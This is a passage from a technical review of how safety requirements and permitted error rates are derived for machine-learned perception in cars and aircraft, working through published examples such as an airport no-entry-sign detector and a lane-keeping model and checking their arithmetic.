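More recent work considers attacks as well as accidents. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) ran safety and security analyses of the same camera perception module side by side. The safety analysis follows ISO 26262. The security analysis follows ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for car cybersecurity, and rates the impact and feasibility of an attack.

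Both analyses found some of the same errors. A network may miss an object unlike anything in its training data, whether the object is there by chance or an attacker put it there. The security analysis gave high ratings to this risk and to manipulated input, such as a sticker that makes the network detect empty road where there is a vehicle. It rated slow output only medium or low. Physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, mattered less for safety, partly because a driver might regain control, but more for security, because an attacker can provoke them deliberately.

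The combination changes how errors should be ranked. An accidental error ranks lower if the situation that causes it is rare, but an attacker creates that situation on purpose, so its rarity in normal traffic gives no protection. The individual ratings carry less weight because Pavlitska and colleagues assigned them by their own judgement and acknowledge using neither incident data nor a wider group of experts.

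A company that analyses only components with an integrity level can also miss errors that cause harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) examines a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A learned component checks whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers let go of the wheel when they need to steer. The paper gives this hazard no integrity level under ISO 26262, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, it rates the hazard's severity as S2 and its controllability as C2, which means that someone could be badly hurt and developers have to assess the remaining risk.

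### The same miss on the pavement and in the road

Whether a detector's error can cause harm depends on the situation. Missing a woman who is walking along the pavement changes nothing if the car would have driven past her anyway, but missing her when she is standing in the lane can kill her. The same applies to road signs. Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that missing a speed-limit sign is less risky on an empty motorway than on a busy one.

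Kaul and colleagues measure a miss by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. For an object standing still in the car's path, their equations reduce to

*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*))

where *a* is the braking needed, *v* the car's speed, *R* the distance to the object and *t* the system's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. They put the physical limit of braking at 10 m/s². For a car travelling at 50 km/h, the formula gives these values:

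| Distance at which the detector finds her | Braking needed | Class used by Kaul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.7 m/s² | Moderate |
| 20 m | 6.1 m/s² | Imminent |
| 13.8 m | 10 m/s² | Imminent, at the physical limit |
| 12 m | 12.3 m/s² | Beyond the limit, so the car hits her |

The car takes 1.9 seconds to close from 40 metres to 13.8 metres. A missed detection that starts at 40 metres is therefore minor if it lasts half a second, but probably fatal if it lasts two seconds. Each entry on the list of errors should include how long the error lasts as well as where it occurs.

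Kaul and colleagues score a phantom object by the total speed that the car would lose in braking for it. One phantom that required gentle braking of about 1.5 m/s² over 24 images (12 seconds) scored 17.5 m/s, almost twice as much as one that required 6.4 m/s² over three images. The score measures disruption well but is questionable as a measure of danger, since short, hard braking leaves the driver behind less time to react.

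They applied these measures to three detection systems on two large sets of recorded drives. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. The number of errors was also a poor indicator of their effect on driving. In one set of recordings, one system, AB3DMOT, produced 10% fewer phantom cars than another, CenterPoint, but its phantoms lasted longer and would have caused a 50% greater loss of speed. In the other set, CenterPoint's phantoms would have caused the greater loss.

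The critical errors that remain depend heavily on the test used to decide whether a collision was possible. Kaul and colleagues first used a broad test, which ignores lanes and assumes that either vehicle may speed up, brake or swerve within certain limits. It left 2,946 critical misses in one data set. About 90% of those involving cars were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A narrower test, which follows only one predicted movement for each vehicle, left 47, though it can overlook collisions that a later manoeuvre would cause. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to pick out cases to examine, not to certify that a vehicle is safe.

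#### Measures weighted by relevance

Other researchers build relevance into the score they use to compare detectors. Liao and colleagues check whether the box a detector draws around an object covers the whole object as seen from the car, and whether the box is no farther away than the object really is. The second check matters because a box that is too far away can cause a crash, while one that is slightly too close only makes the ride a little less comfortable. They compared several scores with the rate of collisions in a driving simulator. The absolute correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for the usual measure, mean average precision, and 0.93 for a combined score that includes their two checks.

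They also used the idea in training, by giving more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. In a driving model called SparseDrive, this reduced the collision rate by nearly 30%. This result is the strongest of these because it concerns what the vehicle does, not only how well a score predicts the vehicle's behavior.

Researchers don't agree on what such a score should include. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines the quality of a detection, the relevance of the object and the time that detection takes. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, because errors in one can make errors in the other more dangerous. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe errors and counts only objects that affect planning and are not hidden. Excluding hidden objects seems risky, since a child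 half hidden behind a parked van is a pedestrian the car should detect early.

A more direct approach is to run the planning software twice, once with the detector's output and once with the true objects, and judge each error by how much it changes the planned path. But the result holds only for that planner. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) tested switching a car from low-compute to higher-compute perception. With one published planner, the switch changed the safety score in only 5 of 1,440 situations. With another, it made the score worse in 44% of the situations where it had any effect. Using the higher-compute perception only in the 20% of situations where it helped most would have reduced the safety loss by 14.7%, compared with 9.8% for using it everywhere. Events that affected safety were rare in this test, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a team that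 replaces its planner will probably need to rank the errors again, even if the detector stays the same.

A further problem is that there are too many situations to analyse individually. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, list 22 things that can degrade a camera image, such as a scratched lens or low light, and sort them into five groups. Combining conditions within each group gives 252 situations in total. Combining them across groups as well would give about 80 million, even without counting the different places a pedestrian could be standing. They leave the choice of which situations to examine first to later work.

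### Do different analysts find the same errors?

If the list depends on who writes it, the criteria derived from it do too. To test whether it does, several teams can analyse the same system independently and compare their results. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes this test but does not carry it out, and nobody seems to have published one for a learned perception function. The paper identifies a likely source of disagreement. Analysts draw the control structure from their own point of view, and every later step of STPA builds on that drawing. Fixed instructions for drawing it, and a minimum set of questions that every analyst must answer, should reduce the variation.

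Indirect evidence suggests that the variation is considerable. Patel and colleagues, who reviewed 51 papers related to ISO 21448, list reliance on expert knowledge as one source of variation. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared several ways of using ChatGPT for the same STPA task. Analysts who only asked it questions, even repeatedly, found only some of the hazards and causes. When experts reviewed and organised every step, the coverage was comprehensive. The chatbot is long out of date, but the comparison shows how much the result can depend on how people work, even with the same method and tool.

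Developers can estimate how many dangerous errors they have missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 40 errors and the other finds 35, with 28 in common. Together they have found 47. If the teams worked independently and every error was equally easy to find, the expected total is 40 × 35 / 28 = 50, so about three errors remain undiscovered. In practice the number is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

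### When one network drives the car

The analysis so far assumes that a perception function passes a list of objects to a planner. In newer systems, developers often train everything from camera to steering together. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two such designs. A modular end-to-end system still has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, while a monolithic one is a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking.

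Ordinary STPA treats either design as one black box. For the modular design, Kou and colleagues look for unsafe actions inside each part and between the parts. Their analysis also covers the earlier stages of development, from data collection to verification. In a motorway driving function, they found hazards that begin in these stages. For example, if developers leave certain scenes out when they plan the data collection, the training data will be biased. Relevance-weighted measures still work in this design. SparseDrive, the model that Liao and colleagues improved, is modular.

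Engineers have much less to analyse in a monolithic network. It does not output detected pedestrians, for example, so they cannot say that it missed one or put one in the wrong place. The Austrian Institute of Technology's guide *Derive Safety Requirements for Automated Driving* limits its fault-tree method to functions that sense, plan and act in sequence. Kou and colleagues do not cover monolithic networks either.

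The losses, hazards and unsafe control actions still apply, because they describe what the vehicle does. Engineers can still require the car to brake in time for a person standing in the lane, use the formula above to work out what "in time" means at each speed, and test this in a simulator or on a track. But when the car fails, they cannot easily tell whether the network did not detect the person or detected her and responded wrongly. That makes it hard to know which training data to add, and impossible to give perception and planning separate shares of the tolerated failure rate. However, engineers no longer have to estimate how a planner will react to a detector's mistakes, because every test measures the behaviour of the whole system.

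## Calculating a permitted error rate: sign detection on an aircraft

Once engineers know which errors are dangerous, they have to decide how often each may happen. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) calculates this for a learned function on an aircraft, starting from the failure rate that aviation regulators tolerate and ending with a minimum number of test images. Ganesh Pai, an engineer with the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, calls this an initial method and says that, to his knowledge, nobody had made the connection systematically before. The arithmetic is simple enough to repeat by hand, so readers can easily see which assumptions the result depends on.

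The function helps pilots while an aircraft taxis. A forward-facing camera films the airport, and a deep neural network detects the no-entry signs that mark areas closed to aircraft. When it detects one, the system alerts the crew in the cockpit. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai's derivation covers only the alert.

### From a missing alert to a failure budget

The pilots, who watch for the signs, are the main protection against taxiing into a closed area. The alert is a backup for when they are distracted. A missing alert therefore counts as a minor failure, the mildest aviation class for which Pai's source gives a number. It may happen at most 10⁻³ times per flight hour.

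A fault tree then divides this allowance among the possible causes. The alert can fail because of the cockpit warning system, the controller that triggers the alert, a random hardware fault, or the machine-learning component. The parts form a single chain with no backup, so any one of these causes is enough to make the alert fail.

The component's failure budget, its share of the tolerated failure probability, follows in three steps:

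1. Pai assumes an average flight of four hours. At 10⁻³ per hour, that allows 4 × 10⁻³ failures per flight.
2. The component gets 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, which is a tenth of the total.
3. An aircraft meets two no-entry signs per flight on average, so the budget for each is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000.

Pai describes the last figure as a limit per taxi operation. A flight has two taxi operations, one before take-off and one after landing, so the figure is consistent with that description if the aircraft encounters one sign during each.

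The second step involves judgement. Engineers propose shares using rules of thumb, then use the tree to check that the total stays within the allowance. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) designed the original system and set this share in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. Pai keeps it so that the two studies can be compared, and notes that a different share would change the numbers but not the method.

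Pai, however, corrects the tree. Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, but an alert can also be missing while all the equipment is running, because the network did not recognise the sign. Pai also moves the software that combines the results from several images out of the brake controller and into the machine-learning component. The limit of one in 5,000 therefore applies to the component's final result for a sign, not to the network's result for a single image.

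### Why the network gets twelve images

The time available depends on how quickly the aircraft can stop. Pai takes the 12-image window from the earlier study without repeating its derivation, but the figures he lists give about the same number.

At the top taxi speed of 30 knots (15.4 m/s), a pilot who needs three seconds to react travels 46 metres before braking. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 metres. The network has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find the sign. Twelve images in 1.2 seconds is about ten per second.

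The criterion therefore depends on the braking rate. If a wet surface allowed only 4 m/s², nine metres would remain, enough for five or six images. At 3 m/s², there would be no time left.

The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.

### From one sign in 5,000 to one image in ten

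Suppose the network misses the sign in any one image with probability *p*, and a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability that the component fails to confirm the sign is

*P*(failure) = Σ *C*(12, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to *i* = 12

Here *C*(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. With a miss rate of 10%, the terms are:

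| Misses in 12 images | Number of ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 9 | 220 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 to 12 | 79 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The component would miss one sign in 20,000, which uses a quarter of the budget. At a miss rate of about 12.4%, the total reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴, the whole budget. Pai sets the criterion at 10%, which leaves a margin.

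If the component had to decide from a single image, the network could miss only 0.02% of signs. When the component combines 12 images and the misses are independent, the network can miss more than 600 times as many.

The limit also depends on how many detections the component requires. The network may miss up to 8.3% of images if the component requires seven detections, and up to 17.2% if it requires five. (Pai reads slightly higher values, 8.7% and 17.7%, from a graph.) Requiring fewer detections allows a weaker network, but also makes it easier for a few false detections to trigger an alert.

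Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of five and a miss rate of up to 19%. Under the binomial formula, these values give a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the budget. They used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when events are rare, but misses at 19% are not rare, and there cannot be more than 12 of them. According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged that the binomial distribution is more precise but gave little justification for not using it.

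### How many test images are needed

Developers now have a limit on the network, but they need one that they can test. Pai writes ten requirements, some of which express the same limit twice, once as misses and once as detections. The main ones are:

| What the limit applies to | Limit |
|---|---|
| One encounter with a sign | The component fails to confirm it with a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A window of 12 images | The component confirms the sign after at least 6 detections |
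| One image | The network misses the sign with a probability of at most 10% |
| All images from the operating domain | The network's true error rate is at most 12.4% |
| The test set | The network's recall is at least 0.9 |

A recall of 0.9 is the same as a miss rate of 10%.

Pai also limits the proportion of misses in a window to 18.7%, which is the average for a 10% miss rate plus one standard deviation. This requirement is harder to interpret. The component can tolerate six misses in a window of 12, but three are enough to exceed the limit. A network that misses 10% of images at random would exceed it in about 11% of windows. If developers applied the limit to every window, they would reject a network that comfortably meets the safety requirement.

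The true error rate, which Pai calls the generalisation error, is the rate over every image the network could meet in operation. Nobody can measure it directly, so developers estimate it from a test set. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate is likely to be from the truth. To keep the error of the estimate within *ε*, except with a probability of at most *δ*, the number of independent test images has to be at least

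*n* = ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

A network that misses 10% in the test may really miss up to 12.4% before it exceeds the budget. Pai allows the estimate to be wrong by half of that difference, so *ε* is 0.012. He sets *δ* to 0.001, which gives

*n* = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.601 / 0.000288 ≈ 26,393

A network that passes this test very probably misses no more than 11.2% of images. If it missed images at that rate and the misses were independent, the component would use only about half of its budget.

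The choice of *ε* affects the sample size far more than the choice of *δ*. Without the safety factor of one half, about 6,600 images would be enough. If the developers aimed for a miss rate of 11% instead of 10%, they would have less room between the test limit and the true limit and would need about 78,000 images. A slightly better network can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed. Pai chooses *δ* to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective. This is a convention, since the objective concerns how often an alert may fail and *δ* concerns how often a test may mislead, but the sample size is less sensitive to it.

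Pai points out that Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of errors. The normal approximation to the binomial would give about 6,800 images for the same values. He also suggests using the inequality to find the size of the training set. This is more doubtful because developers fit the network to the training images, so its errors on them are not an independent sample of its later performance.

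Independence is also hard to achieve in the test set. Twelve images of the same sign from the same approach show nearly the same scene, so to collect 26,393 independent images, developers would need a separate approach for each image, rather than 2,200 approaches with twelve images each. At two signs per flight, that is more than 13,000 flights.

### Can a deterministic network have a failure probability?

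So far the calculation has treated the network's misses like the failures of a lamp or a relay. But a trained network that no longer learns is deterministic. If it misses a sign in an image, it will miss that sign every time it receives the same image.

Aviation does not assign failure probabilities to ordinary software, for much the same reason. A program does not wear out; it either contains an error or does not. The guidelines therefore specify only how rigorously software must be developed, as the integrity levels for car software do, and fault trees usually leave out software errors. Pai departs from this practice by including the network's misses in the tree and assigning them a probability.

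His justification is that the network is deterministic but the images it receives are not. Weather, light, the position of the aircraft and the condition of the sign vary from one approach to the next, so each possible image *x* has some probability of occurring. The failure probability is the total probability of the images that the network gets wrong:

*P*(failure) = Σ *P*(*x*), summed over all images *x* with a wrong output

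This is also the generalisation error if every wrong answer counts as one and every right answer as zero. Pai can therefore use this standard machine-learning measure as the failure probability in a fault tree.

As an invented example, suppose a network misses 5% of images by day and 40% at night, and an airline's aircraft meet one sign in ten at night. The failure probability per image is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%, which is within the limit. If another airline meets a third of its signs at night, the probability rises to 16.7% and the same network exceeds the limit. The probability therefore depends on both the network and its operating domain. Pai accepts this consequence and requires developers to describe the operating domain carefully, including how long the mix of inputs will stay stable.

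The argument is sound, but it also implies that ordinary software has a failure probability, which aviation does not accept. Ordinary software also fails on some inputs and not on others, so the same calculation would apply to it. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Pai (2023) reported that the question of failure rates was controversial in the committees drafting an aviation standard for machine learning. The European Union's aviation regulator accepted failure rates for learned models, and Pai thought this contradicted its position that software has no failure rate.

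There may be a practical reason to treat neural networks differently from ordinary programs. When testers find an error in an ordinary program, programmers correct it, and any errors that remain are usually too rare to measure. A network that misses one image in ten will make errors in any reasonable test. Its developers cannot remove them one by one, so a measured error rate is the most useful description of its behavior.

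Where a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA's 2024 guidance still calls for performance measures that give a conservative estimate of each failure's probability. EASA concedes in a footnote that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis is "challenging". Ranieri, Lecis and Castaldi (2025), in *AI Safety*, respond to the same request with another way to link a yes-or-no classifier's performance to its failures.

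### When the misses come together

The binomial formula requires the misses to be independent, as well as a failure probability for one image. The misses in the day-and-night example are not independent, because if the network has just missed a sign, the image was probably taken in the dark, and the network is likely to miss the sign again.

The effect on safety is severe. At night, with a miss rate of 40% per image, the component fails to confirm 16% of signs, even if the misses within each night-time approach are independent. Night approaches are a tenth of the total, so it misses 1.6% of all signs. Three networks that all meet the limit of 10% per image can therefore differ enormously:

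| How the network misses signs | Average miss rate per image | Signs that the component misses | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, in 10% of images | 10% | 1 in 20,000 | A quarter |
| In 5% of images by day and 40% at night | 8.5% | 1 in 63 | 79 times |
| In every image for 10% of signs, never for the rest | 10% | 1 in 10 | 500 times |

The last network would be about as likely as the first to pass a recall test on 26,393 independent images. The budget allows no more than one encounter in 5,000 to involve a sign that the network cannot recognise at all. One faded sign at a busy airport could push the rate above that limit.

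Changing the severity of the failure shows how much the formula relies on independence. If a missing alert were a major failure, with a target of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, the same steps would give a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, but the permitted miss rate per image would only fall from 12.4% to about 6%. For a catastrophic failure, with a target a million times stricter than the original one, the permitted miss rate would still be 1.6%. It stays this high because seven independent misses in 12 images become extremely unlikely as the miss rate falls. Real misses have common causes such as fog, glare or dirt on the lens, so this calculation does not justify trusting a network with a recall of 98.4% to prevent a catastrophe.

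A study of neural networks by EASA and the company Daedalean describes when to expect each kind of error. Sometimes a network fails on one image because of a small irregularity in what it has learned, and changing a single pixel might correct the result. Such an error is little help in predicting whether the network will fail on the next image. But if the network is working in conditions for which it had little training data, or where the task is harder, it is also more likely than usual to fail on the next image. Like the National Academies, the study therefore recommends looking at different parts of the operating domain separately. In the example above, separate results for day and night would reveal the problem immediately.

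Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent, but says he uses the binomial formula only to set the requirements, and that developers must not use it to show they have met them. They have to test the component on realistic sequences of dependent images, against all the requirements, including the one that limits missed signs per encounter. The third network in the table would fail this test because it misses one sign in ten.

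If developers verify the encounter limit directly, the component meets its budget whether or not the formula is correct. The derived recall of 0.9 then serves as a design target for the network and an early warning if the network falls short, but not as evidence that the component is safe.

Pai goes further and calls his requirements the tolerable worst case. He reasons that random behaviour lies between a component that is always right and one that is always wrong, so any component that meets requirements based on random behaviour will also meet the budget. This is true if the requirements include the encounter limit, but not for the limit per image alone, as the third network shows. The permitted miss rate per image ranges from 12.4% if misses are independent to 0.02% if they always come together. The formula gives the higher figure, which could be too strict only if misses were spread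 more evenly than chance, and that is unlikely for a camera approaching a sign.

Testing encounters directly also requires a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the component misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, developers need about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss. For the 99.9% confidence that Pai uses in his image test, they need about 34,500. That is not many more than the 26,393 separate approaches that the image test would require, and testing encounters requires no assumption about how misses are distributed within an approach. Developers who could run Pai's image test in full would therefore learn more by recording whole approaches and counting the signs that the component fails to confirm.

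The image test still has advantages. Developers can run it before the rest of the component exists, and it gives a result even when the network makes errors. If a direct test permits no misses and one occurs, developers have to start again with a larger sample.

### False alarms and other omissions

Pai counts only missed signs. He assumes that every approach in the calculation has a real no-entry sign, and that the airport contains nothing else the network could mistake for one. But the failure at the top of his fault tree also includes alerts that appear when there is no sign. The error budget must cover these alerts too, so his requirements are more lenient than they should be, as he acknowledges. He proposes extending the binomial model to more than two outcomes so that it also covers false detections and wrong classes.

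Dependence between images would cause the same difficulty there. If a network wrongly detected a sign in 1% of images, with each error independent of the others, the chance of six or more false detections in a window of 12 would be about one in a billion. But if it consistently mistook one red advertisement for a no-entry sign, every aircraft that taxied past would get a false alert.

A limit that sounds demanding can permit far more errors than the budget allows if it is not derived from that budget. An earlier case study on airport signs, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics, sets a minimum precision of 95%, meaning that at least 95% of reported signs must be real. In Pai's system, with two real signs per flight, that precision would permit about one false alert every ten flights, roughly 260 times the component's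 whole budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. The earlier case study concerned a different system, which reads several kinds of sign, so the comparison does not show that its limit is wrong.

The derivation also leaves out robustness. Pai assumes a working, correctly calibrated camera and error-free transmission of the images. He regards most failures under disturbance as a sign that the developers described the operating domain too narrowly. A wet lens, for example, belongs in the description if aircraft taxi in the rain. For future work, he suggests dividing the permitted error of 12.4% into one share for disturbed images and another for ordinary new images. This would keep the total unchanged, but it leaves open how large each share should be and how often each disturbance occurs.

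Finally, the formula works only for outputs that are either right or wrong. Many learned functions estimate a quantity, such as the distance to a sign or how far the aircraft is from the centre of the taxiway, and Pai leaves these regression tasks to later work. An estimate of distance is almost never exactly right, so before engineers could count misses, they would have to decide how many metres of error make the aircraft stop too late.

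## Calculating criteria for cars: lane keeping, stop signs and pedestrians

Pai could start from a failure rate tolerated in aviation. For cars, ISO 21448 leaves that rate to the developer, so researchers need another starting point. Three worked examples, on lane keeping, stop signs and pedestrians, show how they have tried to find one. Richard Hawkins of the University of York wrote or co-wrote all three, so their similarities are not independent support for the approach. The lane-keeping example contains the most calculation.

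### From 10⁻⁸ failures per hour to 143 frames

Shahbeigi and colleagues consider a car 1.8 metres wide travelling at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h) in a US highway lane 3.7 metres wide. A learned model finds the lane markings in each camera image, or frame. A tracker uses the markings to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers accordingly.

The first requirement applies to the whole vehicle, whose probability of leaving the safe drivable area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. At about 110 km/h, that is less than one failure in 11 billion kilometres. The risk budgets follow a 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz on a formal model of safe self-driving cars. The budget for perception is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a little less than half of the total.

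The perception system must therefore meet two criteria. The error in the car's estimated sideways position may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. When no lane markings are detected, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier frames for at most 0.94 seconds. A later requirement limits undetected markings to fewer than 94 frames, which suggests that the camera takes 100 frames per second. If so, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres.

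The figure of 0.66 metres looks reasonable. A centred car has 0.95 metres of lane on each side, so if it steers by an estimate that is off by 0.66 metres, it still has 0.29 metres left. But Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivation to a longer paper, and the case study doesn't explain why the limit is 143 frames.

Perception's share of the budget has weaker support. It relies on failure data that Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023) gathered from public sources in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*. They warn that manufacturers keep most of their test data secret, and that an earlier list took its radar figure from a 1954 publication. Their own estimate for pedestrian detection by camera and lidar (a laser scanner) is 0.114 failures per hour, based on a test in which a detector reached 99.16% accuracy over 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds. Richter and colleagues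 treat the remaining 0.84% as the chance of one failure in 267 seconds. But if the accuracy is a share of frames, the detector made about 67 errors, or 900 per hour. The case study does not state which of the published rates it uses or show how it calculated the 4.7 × 10⁻⁹.

### A template for the requirement

To write requirements for the machine-learning component, Shahbeigi and colleagues use a fixed order of slots:

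[context] [condition] [metric] SHALL [relation] [acceptance criteria] [input number] [probability of failure] [confidence]

With the figures above, a requirement could read: "On a motorway in sunshine, when lane markings are visible, the sideways error of the detected markings shall not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour." The template also has a slot for confidence, which this example leaves empty. In the template, "acceptance criteria" means the limit on the measure, not the level of risk that society tolerates.

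The template extends FRET, an existing format for components that always behave the same way. The input number sets the time window, which is 143 frames here.

The context slot also deals with robustness. Engineers start with a small part of the operating domain, such as a road in sunshine, and derive the limits for it. They then add parts that differ in at least one attribute, such as a road in rain, until the parts together cover everything that affects the model. This includes road surface quality but probably not air temperature, though engineers record that they left it out. The model has to meet its performance criteria in every part, so good results in sunshine cannot make up for poor ones in rain. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate the numbers for only one part.

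### The growth model

A developer who tests a model on individual frames needs a limit per frame. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They do not explain this figure. It is about an eighth of perception's hourly budget, but it applies to those 143 frames rather than to an hour.

If frames were independent, as in the binomial method for the aircraft, the model could be wrong in 86% of them, since 0.86 multiplied by itself 143 times is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. That would be absurd for a lane detector. Shahbeigi and colleagues instead assume that errors persist, and that the probability of an error grows by 5% with each frame. They give the inputs and the result but not the formula. Multiplying the probabilities for all 143 frames reproduces their result:

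*p* × 1.05*p* × 1.05²*p* × … × 1.05¹⁴²*p* = *p*¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.027. The model may be wrong in 2.7% of frames, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973.

From the 76th frame on, the factors exceed 1 and so are no longer probabilities. The last one is about 28. If the formula capped them at 1, it would permit errors in about 24% of frames. Only this mathematical flaw makes the uncapped formula much stricter than the assumption behind it.

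The result also depends heavily on the 5%, for which Shahbeigi and colleagues give no source:

| Assumed growth per frame | Permitted errors per frame | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent frames) | 86% | 0.138 |
| 2% | 21% | 0.789 |
| 3% | 10.6% | 0.894 |
| 5% | 2.7% | 0.973 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.999 |

The safety target, by contrast, barely affects the required accuracy. If society tolerated a million times as many failures, raising the limit for the window to 6 × 10⁻⁴, the required accuracy would fall only from 0.973 to 0.970. Although the calculation starts from the tolerated harm, the growth rate and the length of the window determine nearly all of the answer. Developers could measure the growth rate by counting how often an error in one frame of a recorded drive continues into the next. This would improve the derivation more than a better estimate of the tolerated failure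 rate.

Some errors do not fit the model. If a gap in the training data makes the detector fail on a certain kind of road surface, it will fail in every frame until the surface changes. Shahbeigi and colleagues say that developers must eliminate such failures and must repeat the safety process if validation reveals any reproducible failure. Read literally, the rule is too strict, because a trained network repeats every error when it receives the same frame. The rule makes sense for errors that recur throughout a stretch of road.

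### Why the requirement is 0.889

Shahbeigi and colleagues calculated a value of 0.973 but set the requirement at 0.889. They say they balanced the calculated value against safeguards elsewhere in the architecture and against the results of offline validation. The lower requirement allows 11.1% of frames to be wrong instead of 2.7%, about four times as many.

This weakens their claim that the derivation makes the link from the component's requirement to the model's accuracy explicit. A table connects every requirement to the one above it and to a written justification, so an engineer who changes the width of the lane can see which criteria to reconsider. But the engineer cannot work out what the new accuracy should be, because no calculation leads to 0.889. The growth formula would have produced that figure with a growth rate of 2.93%, and no one has shown that 5% is more realistic.

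The lower figure may well be safe, because a good tracker can discard many wrong detections. But a factor of four would be justified only if the failure budget included the tracker as a separate item, with a measured rate at which it catches errors. The reference to validation results is more worrying, because it leaves open whether the limit is based on what road safety requires or on what a model could achieve.

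Shahbeigi and colleagues derive the criteria for recall and precision from the stricter limit of 2.7% and a second limit, which allows the model to report no marking in at most 79.8% of frames. This second figure comes from the 94-frame limit and assumes that frames are independent. With the 5% growth used for accuracy, it would be about 8%. The resulting criteria are a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. The two limits alone would permit a recall of 0.882 or a precision of 0.866, so the published values must also depend on a choice about how to divide the errors between missed and false markings.

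A recall of 0.910 is also hard to reconcile with 2.7% wrong frames. A model that misses 9% of markings can keep wrong frames to 2.7% only if fewer than a third of all frames contain a marking, but on a motorway nearly all do. If 95% of frames contain one, a model that just meets both criteria has an accuracy of about 0.91, which satisfies the relaxed requirement but not the calculated one.

The last criterion limits the mean squared position error of correctly detected markings to 0.66 metres. But a squared error is in square metres, and a mean of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 81 centimetres. To keep the typical error at 66 centimetres, the limit would have to be 0.44 m². Even that limit would allow a long run of large errors, which the original criterion was meant to prevent, if the other frames were accurate enough to keep the average down.

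### Stop signs: 95% of frames within 80 metres

In January 2025 the British standards body BSI published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for a specification on AI in road vehicles. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example to explain AMLAS, the York procedure that SMIRK's developers followed. In the example, an automated car uses a camera and a learned model to find road signs. If the model misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed.

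Hawkins describes a sensible chain. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, which Paterson and colleagues suggest doing by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing by the number of stop signs in 1,000 miles gives the permitted probability of missing one sign. The frame rate and the decision software determine how many detections the car needs for each sign, and the speed and brakes determine how early it needs them. The example then sets three limits for the component:

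- It detects a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it reports one with a probability below 1% per frame.
- It places the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second limit uses Paterson and colleagues' wording. In the BSI version, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", which a reader could also take to mean that it may report a false sign 98% of the time.

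Neither publication gives numbers for the earlier steps, so no one can check whether 95% is enough. Suppose a car encounters 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss only one. A detector that recognises 19 out of every 20 signs in every frame, but never recognises the other one, scores 95% and misses ten of the 200 signs.

#### What the false-alarm limit leaves to other software

At an assumed 30 frames per second, the model processes 108,000 frames in an hour of driving. If almost none of them contain a stop sign, a limit of 1% false detections per frame permits nearly 1,080 false detections per hour, or about one every 3.3 seconds.

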